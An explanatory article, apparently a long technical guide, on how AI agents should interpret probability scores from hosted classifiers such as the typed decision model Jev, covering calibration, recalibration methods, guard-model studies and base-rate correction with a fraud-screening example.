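# How AI agents should weigh probability scores from third-party classifiers

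## What an agent receives when it asks a classifier for a probability

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can call outside tools. Many of those tools are classifiers, programs that take a case, such as a message or a shell command, and return a *score* between 0 and 1 for how strongly the case appears to belong to a category, such as "fraudulent" or "safe to run". Vendors often market this score as a probability, but whether an agent should treat it as one depends on how the classifier produces it, which cases the developers used to tune the classifier, and how common the category is among the cases the agent handles.

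Physicians reading test results and meteorologists issuing rain forecasts have worked on the same problem for decades. An agent's position is more awkward because it usually buys its scores from a company whose data it has never seen, and it may act on them within a second.

### One call, step by step

For example, an agent might screen a company's incoming messages and decide whether to deliver each one, hold it, or pass it to a person. It receives a request for the accounts department to change a supplier's bank details. The agent sends an outside service the text of the message, whatever it knows about the sender, and the question "Is this message fraudulent?" The service returns 0.90, with no reasons.

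In many systems, ordinary program code then handles the returned probability. Sample code in *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide to one such service, runs an action whenever the number exceeds 0.7. The code can also contain other rules. In a customer-support example from AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the classifier estimates only whether a customer is asking for a refund, while the application checks eligibility and applies the refund limit.

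In other systems, the language model receives the probability as text, and the agent weighs it along with everything else it knows, such as the sender's history, the amount of money at stake, and how often messages in this stream turn out to be fraudulent. The agent has to do this case by case, whereas a developer who sets a threshold of 0.7 has done the weighing in advance.

### How classifiers make their numbers

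Fraud and spam scores usually come from models that developers fit to past cases with known outcomes. In the simplest design, logistic regression, the model adds up weighted features of the message (a new sender, a link that does not match its label) and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. That number estimates the share of frauds among similar cases in the training data. Because fraud is rare, developers often train on a sample with a much higher proportion of fraud than real traffic, which makes the scores too high unless they correct for it.

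Moderation services typically return a separate score for each category of harm, so one message can get 0.8 for harassment and 0.7 for threats. Guard models, which screen what goes into and comes out of other AI systems, are often language models themselves. A developer trains one to write "safe" or "unsafe" and uses the probability of "unsafe" as the next word as the score. If the model's raw outputs for "unsafe" and "safe" are *u* and *s*, the score is e^u / (e^u + e^s). *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) notes in its review of such systems that tools that rank documents by relevance often work the same way, with "yes" and "no". A known fault of this method is that the probability can shift with the wording of the labels or the order of the options, even when the case stays the same.

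AI-text detectors vary more in how they produce a score. Some are classifiers trained on human and machine texts in proportions the developer chose. Others measure how predictable a text is to a language model and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1. A few report the share of a document's sentences that they flag, so a score of 0.90 describes how much of the document looks machine-written and is not a probability. If an agent prompts a chat model for a probability, the model generates the number the same way it generates any other text.

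A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often cases turn out positive, so that, for example, about 90% of the messages it scores 0.90 are fraudulent. These designs don't guarantee calibration, so developers have to fit it or check it against labelled cases. A classifier can sort frauds from honest messages very well without being calibrated.

### Typed decision models

On 15 September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that takes any question in plain language and returns numerical scores without writing any text. Until then, a developer who wanted a classifier for an unusual category either collected labelled examples and trained one, or prompted a chat model and parsed its reply. According to Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*, the share of teams that used Jev in its first 24 hours on Vercel's gateway was more than twice the first-day share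 for any other recent model.

Competitors followed within weeks. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) describes Microsoft-Decision-1, and *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)* (Zinner, 2026) compares Jev with that model, Clef, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. Tang and Zheng counted at least fifteen open systems with a similar interface by late September.

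One class of classifier is called the *typed decision model*. The caller supplies the text or data to examine, called the "state", and one or more questions, each with a finite list of possible answers. For each question, the model returns a probability distribution over only those answers. The categories come with the request instead of being fixed in training, as they are in a conventional classifier. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation lists three question types and states that the model evaluates each question in a request independently of the others.

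Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) records a real call, made on 21 September, about a support ticket from a customer whose payouts kept failing. The answers came back in 0.45 seconds, and the last column of the table shows some of them.

| Question type | What the caller supplies | What comes back | In the recorded call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Options in no particular order | The chosen option, a probability for each option, a confidence | Team to handle the ticket: billing, 0.97 |
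| Score | Ordered levels, each with a description | A position on the scale, a probability for each level, a confidence | Frustration: third of four levels, 0.66; position 2.34 |
| Noul | A yes/no question or statement | One number from 0 to 1, the probability of yes | Is the customer asking for a refund? 0.07 |

An agent can easily mistake another field for the probability. The "score" field for a Score question is an average of the level numbers, weighted by their probabilities, which is how it comes to 2.34. The "confidence" field for a Choice question rescales the largest probability so that it runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for certainty. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as (n × p − 1) / (n − 1), where n is the number of options and p is the largest probability. If the agent asks its fraud question as a Choice between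 "fraudulent" and "honest" and gets a probability of 0.90 for "fraudulent", the confidence is 0.80. A confidence of 0.90 would correspond to a probability of 0.95.

TypeSafe has probably computed the confidence field in more than one way. In its own quick-start example, which *Jev 図解ガイド* reproduces, the three options have probabilities of 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001, and the confidence is 0.596. The formula gives 0.76, but one minus the normalised entropy of the distribution, a different measure of spread, gives about 0.59. An agent is therefore safer using the probabilities themselves than the confidence field.

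The probabilities have limited resolution. Tang and Zheng cite a study of 2.4 million answers in which every probability was a multiple of 0.01, from 0.01 to 1.00, though the quick-start example shows three decimals. Rounding hardly matters at 0.90, but it matters a good deal near the ends of the scale. A rounded 0.99 covers everything from 0.985 to 0.995, or from one error in 67 to one in 200.

### What TypeSafe says and what it keeps private

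In the launch post *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder Almeida (2026) promises calibrated probabilities with every answer and credits a training method named Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. In a comparison with ordinary language models, the post explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is a weaker claim than calibration. A classifier whose 0.9s are right 60% of the time and whose 0.6s are right 40% of the time satisfies it, but an agent that took either number at face value would be far too confident. TypeSafe's documentation is more careful. According to Imperatrice and colleagues' summary, it describes calibration as a property of groups of predictions that guarantees nothing about a single answer.

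Outsiders cannot check how the training method works. Tang and Zheng report that TypeSafe has not published the architecture, the training data or the reward that the method optimises. The company also gives no results on public benchmarks. Its own evaluations compare Jev with the average answer of two leading language models, which measures agreement between models, not calibration, which requires a comparison with what turned out to be true. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) found no model card, the usual public summary of a model's training and limits, five days after the release. Independent groups have since measured Jev's calibration on particular tasks, with uneven results.

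TypeSafe does acknowledge in its documentation that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic, according to Botmonster Tech. The agent in the mail room therefore cannot use it for questions such as whether an invoice predates the contract it refers to. TypeSafe generally advises asking about one specific thing at a time and combining the answers in code.

### What the caller does not know

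Every score depends on a *reference population*, the mix of cases on which the developers calibrated it, and the caller seldom learns what that mix was. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, explains why this matters for a general-purpose service. Two companies may define spam identically and receive very different mail, yet the same message with the same question gets the same probability at both. If spam makes up 50% of one company's mail and 2% of the other's, a spam score of 0.7 can't be right on average for both unless the messages that get that score happen to contain the same share of spam at each company. Molas concludes that callers should treat Jev's outputs as scores rather than probabilities and recalibrate them on their own labelled examples. The title slightly overstates the case, since a model can be well calibrated for a customer whose mail resembles the reference population.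 However, the customer can't tell from the score whether their mail does.

The definition of a positive is often missing as well. A fraud vendor may have counted as positives only messages that led to a confirmed loss, or everything that users reported, and the two definitions produce different scores for a clumsy but honest sales pitch. With a typed decision model, the caller writes the definition, but this only partly solves the problem. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which researchers swapped the descriptions attached to "yes" and "no", and about half of Jev's answers changed.

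The model behind a name can also change. A request for "jev-latest" goes to whichever model TypeSafe currently assigns to that name. When the company released version 1.14.0 in October, it planned to move the name from 1.13.0 to the new version about a week later, according to *Jev上新，会看图做决策了* (毕, 2026). After that move, code with a threshold tuned on the old version would have called a different model. The release announcement, TypeSafe AI's *Jev*, also offered image input, longer inputs and a new question type as experiments that the company would not vouch for in production. Even within a single version, identical requests sometimes get different answers. Tang and Zheng cite one study in which 4 of 510 labels changed on an exact repeat.

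Last, the caller rarely knows how many cases the vendor used to check calibration, how recent they were, or who labelled them. Fraud labels are especially unreliable because people can't report fraud they haven't noticed. An organisation can avoid some of this problem by training a small decision model on its own documents, as Antunes and colleagues propose for a legal office. Most callers of a hosted service have only a number, a model name and the vendor's assurance.

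### Base rates, odds and Bayes' rule

The caller may know the *base rate* better than the vendor does. This is the share of positive cases in a given population before anyone looks at a score, and statisticians also call it the prevalence or the prior. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with evidence about a single case, and it is easiest to use with odds.

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, and a probability of 0.02 means odds of 1 to 49. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

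posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is when the claim is true than when it is false. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are the odds one should assign to the claim after seeing the evidence. Suppose it rains on one day in five, so the prior odds of rain are 1 to 4, and dark morning cloud is eight times as common on rainy days as on dry ones. On a morning with dark cloud, the odds of rain are 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, and the probability of rain is two thirds. Many statisticians prefer to use the natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, because they can then add instead of multiply.

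In the mail room example, the company knows from past investigations that 2% of the messages in this stream are fraudulent, so of every 1,000 messages, 20 are fraudulent and 980 are legitimate. The classifier has returned 0.90 for the message about the supplier's bank details, and the agent has to decide what probability of fraud to act on.

Taking the 0.90 at face value ignores the 2% base rate, unless the vendor's reference population contained about the same share of fraud, while using the 2% alone discards whatever the classifier detected in the message. An agent could combine the two with Bayes' rule, starting from prior odds of 1 to 49, but it would need a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a score of 0.90 occurs among the 20 frauds than among the 980 honest messages. The service did not return that ratio. If its 0.90 is a probability at all, it is already a posterior that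 includes the base rate of the vendor's reference population.

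## What calibration means and how well hosted classifiers achieve it

Whether the agent can read 0.90 as a probability is a question of calibration. Write S for the score and Y for the truth, with Y = 1 for a fraudulent message and Y = 0 for an honest one. A classifier is calibrated on a population of messages if, for every score s that it returns there,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

A fraud classifier is calibrated if, among messages with score s, the share of frauds is s. For questions with several options, researchers usually check a weaker condition that covers only the option with the highest probability. Among answers with a top probability of 0.90, 90% should be correct. If fewer than 90% are correct, the classifier is overconfident.

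### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is distinct from *discrimination*, which is how well the scores separate fraudulent messages from honest ones. For example, two imaginary classifiers both screen the mail room's 1,000 messages, of which 20 are fraudulent.

Suppose two classifiers score the same 1,000 messages, 20 of which are fraudulent. The first gives every message a score of 0.02. It is perfectly calibrated, because 2% of the messages are fraudulent, but it is useless for deciding which messages to check first. The second gives each fraudulent message 0.80 and each honest message 0.60. Its scores are poorly calibrated, but holding every message that scores above 0.70 would catch all the fraud without delaying any honest messages.

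The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for the constant classifier and 1 for the sorter. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a vendor can quote an excellent AUROC for a classifier even if only 40% of the cases it scores at 0.90 are positive.

### Measuring calibration

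A *reliability diagram* is the standard way to show calibration. The analyst sorts labelled cases into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), then plots each bin's share of positives against its average score. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the scores are too high.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share of positives in bin b|

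Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. When the analyst checks top options instead of a yes/no score, the share of correct answers replaces the share of positives.

The bins can hide errors. Suppose half the messages in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 score 0.82 and are all fraudulent, while the other half score 0.88 and 70% of them are fraudulent. The average score and the share of frauds are both 0.85, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE. The ECE also depends on how many bins the analyst chose, and in small samples chance alone produces gaps between the average score and the share of frauds.

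Rare categories pose a worse problem, because the ECE weights each bin by its traffic. Suppose a classifier gives 970 of the mail room's messages a score of 0.01, and five of them are frauds. It gives the other 30 a score of 0.90, and 15 of those are frauds. The ECE is only about 0.017, even though only half of the messages scored 0.90 are frauds. A buyer who cares about high scores should ask for the results in the high bins separately, with their counts.

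The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average of (s − y)², where y is 1 or 0 according to what turned out to be true. If the true probability of fraud is q, the expected penalty for stating s is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

The value is smallest when s = q, so stating the true probability is always best. Averaged over many cases, the first term on the right measures miscalibration, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains once the score is known. Better discrimination reduces the second term. The constant classifier gets 0 + 0.0196, and the sorter gets 0.354 + 0. Relabelling the sorter's two scores as 0 and 1 would reduce its total to zero.

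A low Brier score is therefore unimpressive by itself when positives are rare, since a constant prediction can achieve 0.0196. It should be compared with the score of a classifier that always returns the base rate. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) included such a baseline in a test of medical triage with four possible actions. The baseline ignored the patient and returned the frequency of each action in earlier data. Its ECE was 0.009, far better than Jev's 0.226, so anyone choosing by ECE alone would have picked it. But its Brier score was 0.730, worse than Jev's 0.610 and close to the 0.75 of a uniform guess.

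### Repairing scores with labelled cases

Recalibration fits a function that maps raw scores to observed frequencies. The common methods differ mainly in how flexible this function is, which affects how many labelled cases they need.

*Temperature scaling* has one adjustable number, T. The analyst converts each score to log-odds, divides by T and converts back. A score of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20; with T = 2 that becomes 1.10, or a probability of 0.75. The analyst picks the T that makes the labelled outcomes most likely, and a few hundred labelled cases can be enough. Scaling keeps the ranking of cases the same, but it can only pull scores towards 0.5 or push them away from it. With T = 2, a score of 0.02 rises to 0.125, so temperature scaling is unsuitable for a fraud classifier whose scores are all too high.

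*Platt scaling* adds a shift. The new log-odds are a × (old log-odds) + b, and the analyst fits a and b by logistic regression on the labelled cases. With a = 0.8 and b = −2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.44. Fitting two parameters doesn't take much data, but the data must include enough positives, and in the mail room a random sample of 1,000 investigated messages contains only about 20 frauds.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Suppose six cases, in order of rising score, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The procedure averages neighbouring values that are in the wrong order, so the second and third cases become 0.5 each. The fourth, at 0, is then below them, so all three become ⅓. The final map is 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. The method can fit any rising curve, but here it assigns a probability of 1 to the highest scores on the basis of only two cases.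 As a rule of thumb, it needs a thousand or more labelled cases, including a good number of positives.

Whichever method the company uses, the labelled cases should come from the stream the agent will work in and include messages the classifier cleared, because a company that investigates only flagged messages has no labels for low scores. The company should also hold back some labelled cases to test the result. If a hosted service rounds scores to two decimals and returns 1.00, the analyst has to cap that score, for example at 0.995, before converting it to log-odds, which would otherwise be infinite.

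### Calibration belongs to a classifier and a population

The definition above applies to one population at a time, as Molas's example of two companies with different amounts of spam showed. So a vendor's claim that a model "is calibrated" means little unless the vendor names the population. The next section shows how to adjust a score when only the base rate differs.

Even within the right population, calibration only describes averages. If 100 messages score 0.90 and 90 of them are fraudulent, the classifier is calibrated at that score. But the 90 frauds might include 78 of the 80 messages from unknown senders and only 12 of the 20 from established suppliers. In that case, an agent that knows the bank-details request came from an established supplier's address should put the probability of fraud at 0.60 rather than 0.90.

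Pooled results can conceal this. Tang and Zheng cite a test of Jev as a detector of misbehaviour by AI systems, in which the ECE was 0.047 over all benchmarks together but the median for a single benchmark was 0.168. Jev's average probability differed from the base rate on each benchmark, and these errors cancelled when the researchers pooled the benchmarks.

### Jev on 37 datasets

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent measurement. Deußer and colleagues sent version 1.13.0 of Jev 346,009 requests drawn from 37 public datasets, including sentiment, routing, moderation, legal clauses and exam questions. They wrote one template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples and then left it unchanged. They also sent the same requests to two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and read the probabilities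 of the answer options directly from each. The results depend heavily on how the caller asks the question.

| Kind of question | What Jev's probabilities did | ECE, Jev | ECE, Qwen | ECE, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice among several options (22 datasets) | Too high for the top option on 20 of 22 datasets | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| One yes/no question (8 datasets) | Average "yes" 0.465; observed 0.518 | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
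| Many labels, one yes/no question each | Average "yes" 0.209; observed 0.041 | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

The ECE of 0.028 for choice questions is good, but three large datasets supply 63% of those answers, and the plain average over the 22 datasets is 0.061. Calibration was worst where accuracy was low. On a dataset of emotions in short texts, accuracy was 58.5% and the ECE was 0.279, although the labels there come from hashtags and are unreliable. Jev and Qwen had nearly the same average ECE, 0.074 and 0.075, across all 33 datasets with a choice or yes/no question. TypeSafe's calibration training therefore gave no overall advantage over a good open model.

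The last row of the table matters most for an agent that asks whether a message is fraudulent, because fraud is a rare label and the agent asks about it alone. Deußer and colleagues asked about many labels one at a time, such as 28 emotions or eight types of unfair contract clause. Most labels were absent from most texts, and the average "yes" probability was five times the true rate. Jev answers each question in isolation, so the request doesn't indicate that only one or two of the 28 emotions usually apply.

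The closest match to the mail room is a set of 755 clauses from German consumer contracts, of which 4.9% are void under German law. The ECE on this set was 0.264. With so few void clauses, an average gap that large must come mostly from scores that are too high. On text-message spam, an easier task, the ECE was 0.033, compared with 0.006 for Qwen.

Jev often ranked cases well even when its probabilities were poorly calibrated. For the unfair contract clauses, the average AUROC was 0.994, but the usual cut-off of 0.5 gave an F1 of only 0.50. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positive cases that are flagged; 1 is perfect.) Cut-offs tuned on 1,000 labelled examples raised F1 to 0.75. For the emotions, the median tuned cut-off was 0.86. Tuning did not help with the German clauses, because Jev could not separate void clauses from valid ones well enough.

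Calibration also failed to carry over when Jev chose actions in a sequence, as an agent's controller would. In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, its top action had an average probability of 0.43 but matched the expert's choice 18% of the time. Part of that gap arises because the expert searches in a fixed order, and a different action may have been just as good. FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice, counts every optimal move as correct. Jev's average probability there was 0.70 for correct moves and 0.69 for wrong ones. But in blackjack, where the visible cards determine the best move, decisions with a probability of at least 0.9 were right 99.9% of the time.

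These figures may make Jev look somewhat better than it is. The datasets are public, and Jev did unexpectedly well on the calculation questions in MMLU, an old English exam benchmark, while both open models did worse on those questions than on the rest of the benchmark. Deußer and colleagues consider exposure during training the most plausible explanation, though they could not confirm it. Jev would not have that advantage on a company's private mail. They also ran each request only once, with one wording.

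### Medicine, triage and political texts

A high score can mean different levels of accuracy on tasks that look alike. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested Jev on exam questions, questions about research abstracts and difficult diagnostic cases. Jev was overconfident on all three, by 6 to 14 percentage points on average. When its chosen answer had a probability of at least 0.9, the answer was correct for 93.4% of exam questions, 87.8% of research questions and 75.9% of diagnostic cases. A hospital that set this cut-off using the exam questions would see nearly four times the error rate it expected on the diagnostic cases.

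On the exam questions, Jev's ECE was 0.063, against 0.146 for the language model GPT-6 Sol, which wrote its probabilities as text. But Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that GPT-6 Sol was at least as accurate as Jev on the half of the answers each model was most confident in. Jev's better calibration did not let them accept more answers at the same accuracy, because that depends on how well the probabilities rank correct answers above wrong ones. For research abstracts, they measured an ECE of 0.141 on 500 questions, close to the 0.129 that Deußer and colleagues found on 1,000 questions from the same source.

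Jev showed a different weakness in the triage test. You et al. used 135 decision points from 62 cases, and at 37 of them the right action was to ask the patient for more information. Jev chose that action three times. When the researchers asked separately whether more information was needed, Jev flagged 36 of the 37 points, but also more than half of the 98 where it was not. They posed this question both as a two-option choice and in Jev's dedicated yes/no format. The decisions were nearly the same, but the Brier scores were 0.276 and 0.215, respectively. A constant probability equal to the share of such cases in earlier data scored 0.199. The sample is small, so the constant's lead may be chance, but Jev's probabilities for this question showed no advantage over it.

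Political scientists have tested whether the probabilities match human judgement. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) reran seven published studies in which language models labelled or compared political material, such as tweets, manifestos and reports of terrorist attacks. They could compare Jev's calibration with that of GPT-6 Luna, a cheap commercial model, on eight reading tasks. Jev had the lower ECE on all eight when they asked each question once and used Luna's token probabilities. In one set of comparisons between political parties, 74% of Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% of Jev's. Jev's advantage disappeared on one task when they averaged over both orders of presentation, and it reversed on another when Luna wrote its probabilities out. The results against Qwen were mixed, much as in the 37-dataset study.

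In these replications, "correct" means agreeing with human coders, who also disagree with one another. That may be the best standard available for a category such as "relevant to content moderation". For fraud, the company wants to know whether fraud actually occurred, and agreement with a reviewer is only a substitute for knowing that.

### Guard models since 2024

Calibration problems in safety classifiers predate typed decision models. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 datasets, using the probabilities the models assigned to words such as "safe" and "unsafe". The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for models' responses, and most of the errors came from overconfidence. Calibration again varied widely between datasets, with Llama-Guard's ECE at 9% on one set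 of prompts and 68% on another. The study excluded hosted moderation services because those services' scores could not simply be read as probabilities.

Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the scores by fitting a temperature on one small dataset and applying it to the others. This barely helped. The error of WildGuard, the best model on prompts, fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, and that of MD-Judge, the best on responses, rose. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. This method measures a model's bias towards each answer by giving it an empty input, then divides that bias out of its scores. It helped most guards slightly on prompts but raised MD-Judge's error on responses from 11.4% to 33.3%. A company without its own labelled data should not rely on either method.

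Later measurements are better, though uneven. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label, and rescaling its scores with a single temperature reduced this to 1.5%. A guard that reasons before answering had 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, so changing the threshold would have almost no effect. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the best average ECE was 8.75%, from the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers in the same comparison, but their probabilities were less reliable.

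Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on a balanced mix of seven benchmarks and found that all six were also overconfident. Rescaling each model's scores with its own temperature cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Hu applied the temperatures within one mix of cases, whereas Liu and colleagues applied a temperature from one dataset to others, which probably explains much of the difference in how well the rescaling worked.

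### What a buyer of scores should demand

Tang and Zheng's audit covers 28 papers on typed decision models that appeared between 19 and 24 September 2026, 22 of which tested Jev. They found that raw calibration varied across workloads. In a study of police crash reports, the average probability was 4.8%, while human reviewers found a rate of 2.7%. Recalibration on labelled reports cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. Temperatures fitted on small pilot samples carried over unevenly, even to new cases of the same kind.

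Tang and Zheng derived a checklist of 14 items for researchers from such failures. Several of the items work equally well as questions to a vendor. The last column shows how many of the papers an item applied to met it, though Tang and Zheng did not score every item.

| What to ask for | What went wrong without it | Papers that met it |
|---|---|---|
| A calibration measurement, preferably on held-out cases and both before and after recalibration | Scores overstated how common a category was | 13 of 17 |
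| Accuracy among the highest-scored cases, task by task | On one empathy task, Jev was highly confident and little better than the base rate | Not scored |
| Confidence intervals or significance tests | Some headline results rest on a single run | 15 of 27 |
| Agreement between repeated, reordered or reworded requests | Equal overall scores hid different decisions | 17 of 26 |
| A test with the option names swapped | Swapping "yes" and "no" cut Jev's AUROC from 0.815 to 0.581 | 1 of 27 |
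| Thresholds fitted on data separate from the test | Thresholds chosen on one set did not always hold on new cases | 7 of 7 |
| The exact model version and test date | A hosted model can change under the same name | Not scored |
| The origin of the texts and labels | In one study, an agent wrote both | Not scored |

A buyer should treat the second row as essential, since an agent usually acts on high scores and the overall ECE gives little information about them. A buyer should also add an item for the share of positives among the cases used to measure calibration, which the checklist does not list separately. Without that figure, the mail room cannot adjust the vendor's 0.90 for its own 2% share of positives.

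## Adjusting a score to the right base rate

Suppose the vendor reports that half the messages it used for calibration were fraudulent. A score of 0.90 is then right for the vendor's sample but far too high for a mail room where 2% of messages are fraudulent. If fraudulent messages look the same in both places, and honest messages do too, the agent can correct the score with one division and one multiplication.

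### The correction step by step

By Bayes' rule, a calibrated score's odds are the reference prior odds times the likelihood ratio of whatever the classifier found in the message, so dividing by the reference prior odds recovers that ratio. Multiplying the result by the prior odds in the agent's own stream gives the odds the agent needs. Write s for the score, r for the reference base rate and b for the base rate in the agent's stream:

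likelihood ratio = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [r / (1 − r)]

corrected odds = likelihood ratio × [b / (1 − b)]

For the message about the supplier's bank details, the score's odds are 9 to 1 and the reference prior odds are 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the mail room's prior odds of 1 to 49 by 9 gives corrected odds of 9 to 49, a probability of 9/58, or 15.5%.

Counting messages gives the same answer. Suppose 45% of frauds and 5% of honest messages score 0.90, a likelihood ratio of 9. In a vendor's sample of 500 frauds and 500 honest messages, 225 frauds and 25 honest messages score 0.90, so 90% of the messages with that score are frauds. In the mail room, 9 of the 20 frauds and 49 of the 980 honest messages score 0.90. The classifier separates the two groups equally well in both cases, but the mail room gets so many honest messages that most of those scoring 0.90 are honest.

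The correction subtracts 3.89 from the log-odds of every score. The order of the messages and the AUROC stay the same, but any threshold has to move. A message must score 0.98 before fraud is as likely as not. Rounding to two decimals also matters more, because a reported score of 0.99 could mean a corrected probability anywhere from 57% to 80%.

The same correction works for questions with several options. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) multiply each option's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescale the results so they add to 1.

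This adjustment assumes *prior shift*, in which only the shares of the classes change. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, when more patients have the disease but it produces the same signs on an X-ray as before. The assumption is plausible for fraud if the same kinds of fraudster write more or less often. It fails if the company attracts a type of fraud that was missing from the vendor's sample, or if its honest suppliers routinely send urgent requests for payment. In either case, the likelihood ratio of 9 no longer applies, and using the correct base rate won't fix the score.

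### When the score already includes the base rate

Now suppose the vendor calibrated the classifier on the company's own past mail, of which 2% was fraudulent. The reference prior odds are 1 to 49, so the likelihood ratio behind a score of 0.90 is 441. Multiplying by the mail room's prior odds, also 1 to 49, gives 0.90 again, so the agent should leave the score unchanged. An agent that lowers the score because fraud is rare would treat the score's odds of 9 to 1 as the likelihood ratio and get 15.5%. It would then judge a message probably honest when 90% of messages with that score are fraudulent.

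The table shows what a score of 0.90 means in the mail room for different reference base rates.

| Reference base rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fraud in the mail room |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 15.5% |
| 20% | 36 | 42.4% |
| 10% | 81 | 62.3% |
| 5% | 171 | 77.7% |
| 2% | 441 | 90.0% |
| 1% | 891 | 94.8% |

An agent that neglects the base rate will estimate 90% when the answer is 15.5%, and one that counts the base rate twice will make the reverse error. The agent can't tell which mistake it is about to make without the reference base rate. A general instruction such as "remember that fraud is rare" prevents neglect but encourages double counting. If the vendor doesn't disclose the reference base rate, the agent has to treat the score's calibration as unknown.

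It is easy to count the base rate twice by accident. If the company has recalibrated the scores on a random sample of its own investigated mail, for example with Platt scaling, the new scores already account for the 2%. A developer who later adds a base-rate correction to the agent's instructions would be correcting for it twice. Similarly, a caller who mentions the 2% in the text sent to a typed decision model cannot tell how much the model has already lowered its score in response.

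### Which base rate to use

The 2% base rate applies to all incoming mail, but an agent that pays for each call may send only the messages that look odd. Suppose it sends 100 of the 1,000 messages, and these include 15 of the 20 frauds, so the base rate among the messages sent is 15%. With a likelihood ratio of 9, a score of 0.90 then means a 61% probability of fraud, about four times the earlier answer.

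The 61% figure is roughly right if the agent chose those messages using information that the classifier doesn't have and that has little to do with the wording, such as the supplier's payment history. But if the agent chose them because of the same urgent wording that raised the classifier's score, it would be counting that evidence twice. The honest messages the agent sent to the classifier would be unusually suspicious, and many of them would also score 0.90. For example, if the agent sent 8 of the 9 frauds with that score and 30 of the 49 honest messages with that score, 8 of the 38 would be frauds, or 21%.

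The formula from Saerens and colleagues assumes that the selection of cases depends only on their class, not on their features. An agent that picks messages by their appearance breaks that assumption, so the company should ideally record the outcomes of the messages the agent sends and recalibrate on those. Until it has enough outcomes, the base rate for all traffic is better if the classifier can see everything that made the agent suspicious, while the rate among the messages sent is better if the agent's reasons are independent of what the classifier sees.

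The base rate also has to be current. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank where complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten after a service outage. If a complaint score of 0.60 was calibrated before the outage, its likelihood ratio is 13.5, and the corrected probability after the outage is 0.90. In this case, an agent that kept using the old base rate would miss complaints.

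### Estimating the base rate without labels

A company that has never investigated a stream can still estimate its base rate from the classifier's outputs on a large batch of messages. The simplest method uses the classifier's known error rates. Suppose labelled tests elsewhere showed that it flags 80% of frauds and 5% of honest messages, and that it now flags 10% of the messages in a new mailbox. If b is the share of frauds in the mailbox,

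0.10 = 0.80 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b)

b = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 6.7%

About 67 of every 1,000 messages are frauds, and the classifier catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 honest messages, so the share of messages it flags is higher than the share that are frauds.

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The same reasoning extends to any number of classes by using the *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the classifier assigns each class to cases of each true class. This method was already standard when Saerens and colleagues wrote in 2002, and Lipton and colleagues later proved bounds on its error. It needs accurate error rates but not calibrated scores, so it works with a biased or overconfident classifier. It becomes unreliable when the classifier flags frauds and honest messages at nearly the same rate, because the formula then divides by a number close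 to zero. Under the same assumptions, a significant change in the flagged share is evidence that the base rate has changed.

Saerens and colleagues instead use the scores themselves. Their method is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting models when some of the data, here the labels, are missing. It starts from the reference base rate and repeats two steps:

1. Correct every score with the prior-shift formula, using the current estimate of the base rate.
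2. Average the corrected probabilities, and take that average as the new estimate.

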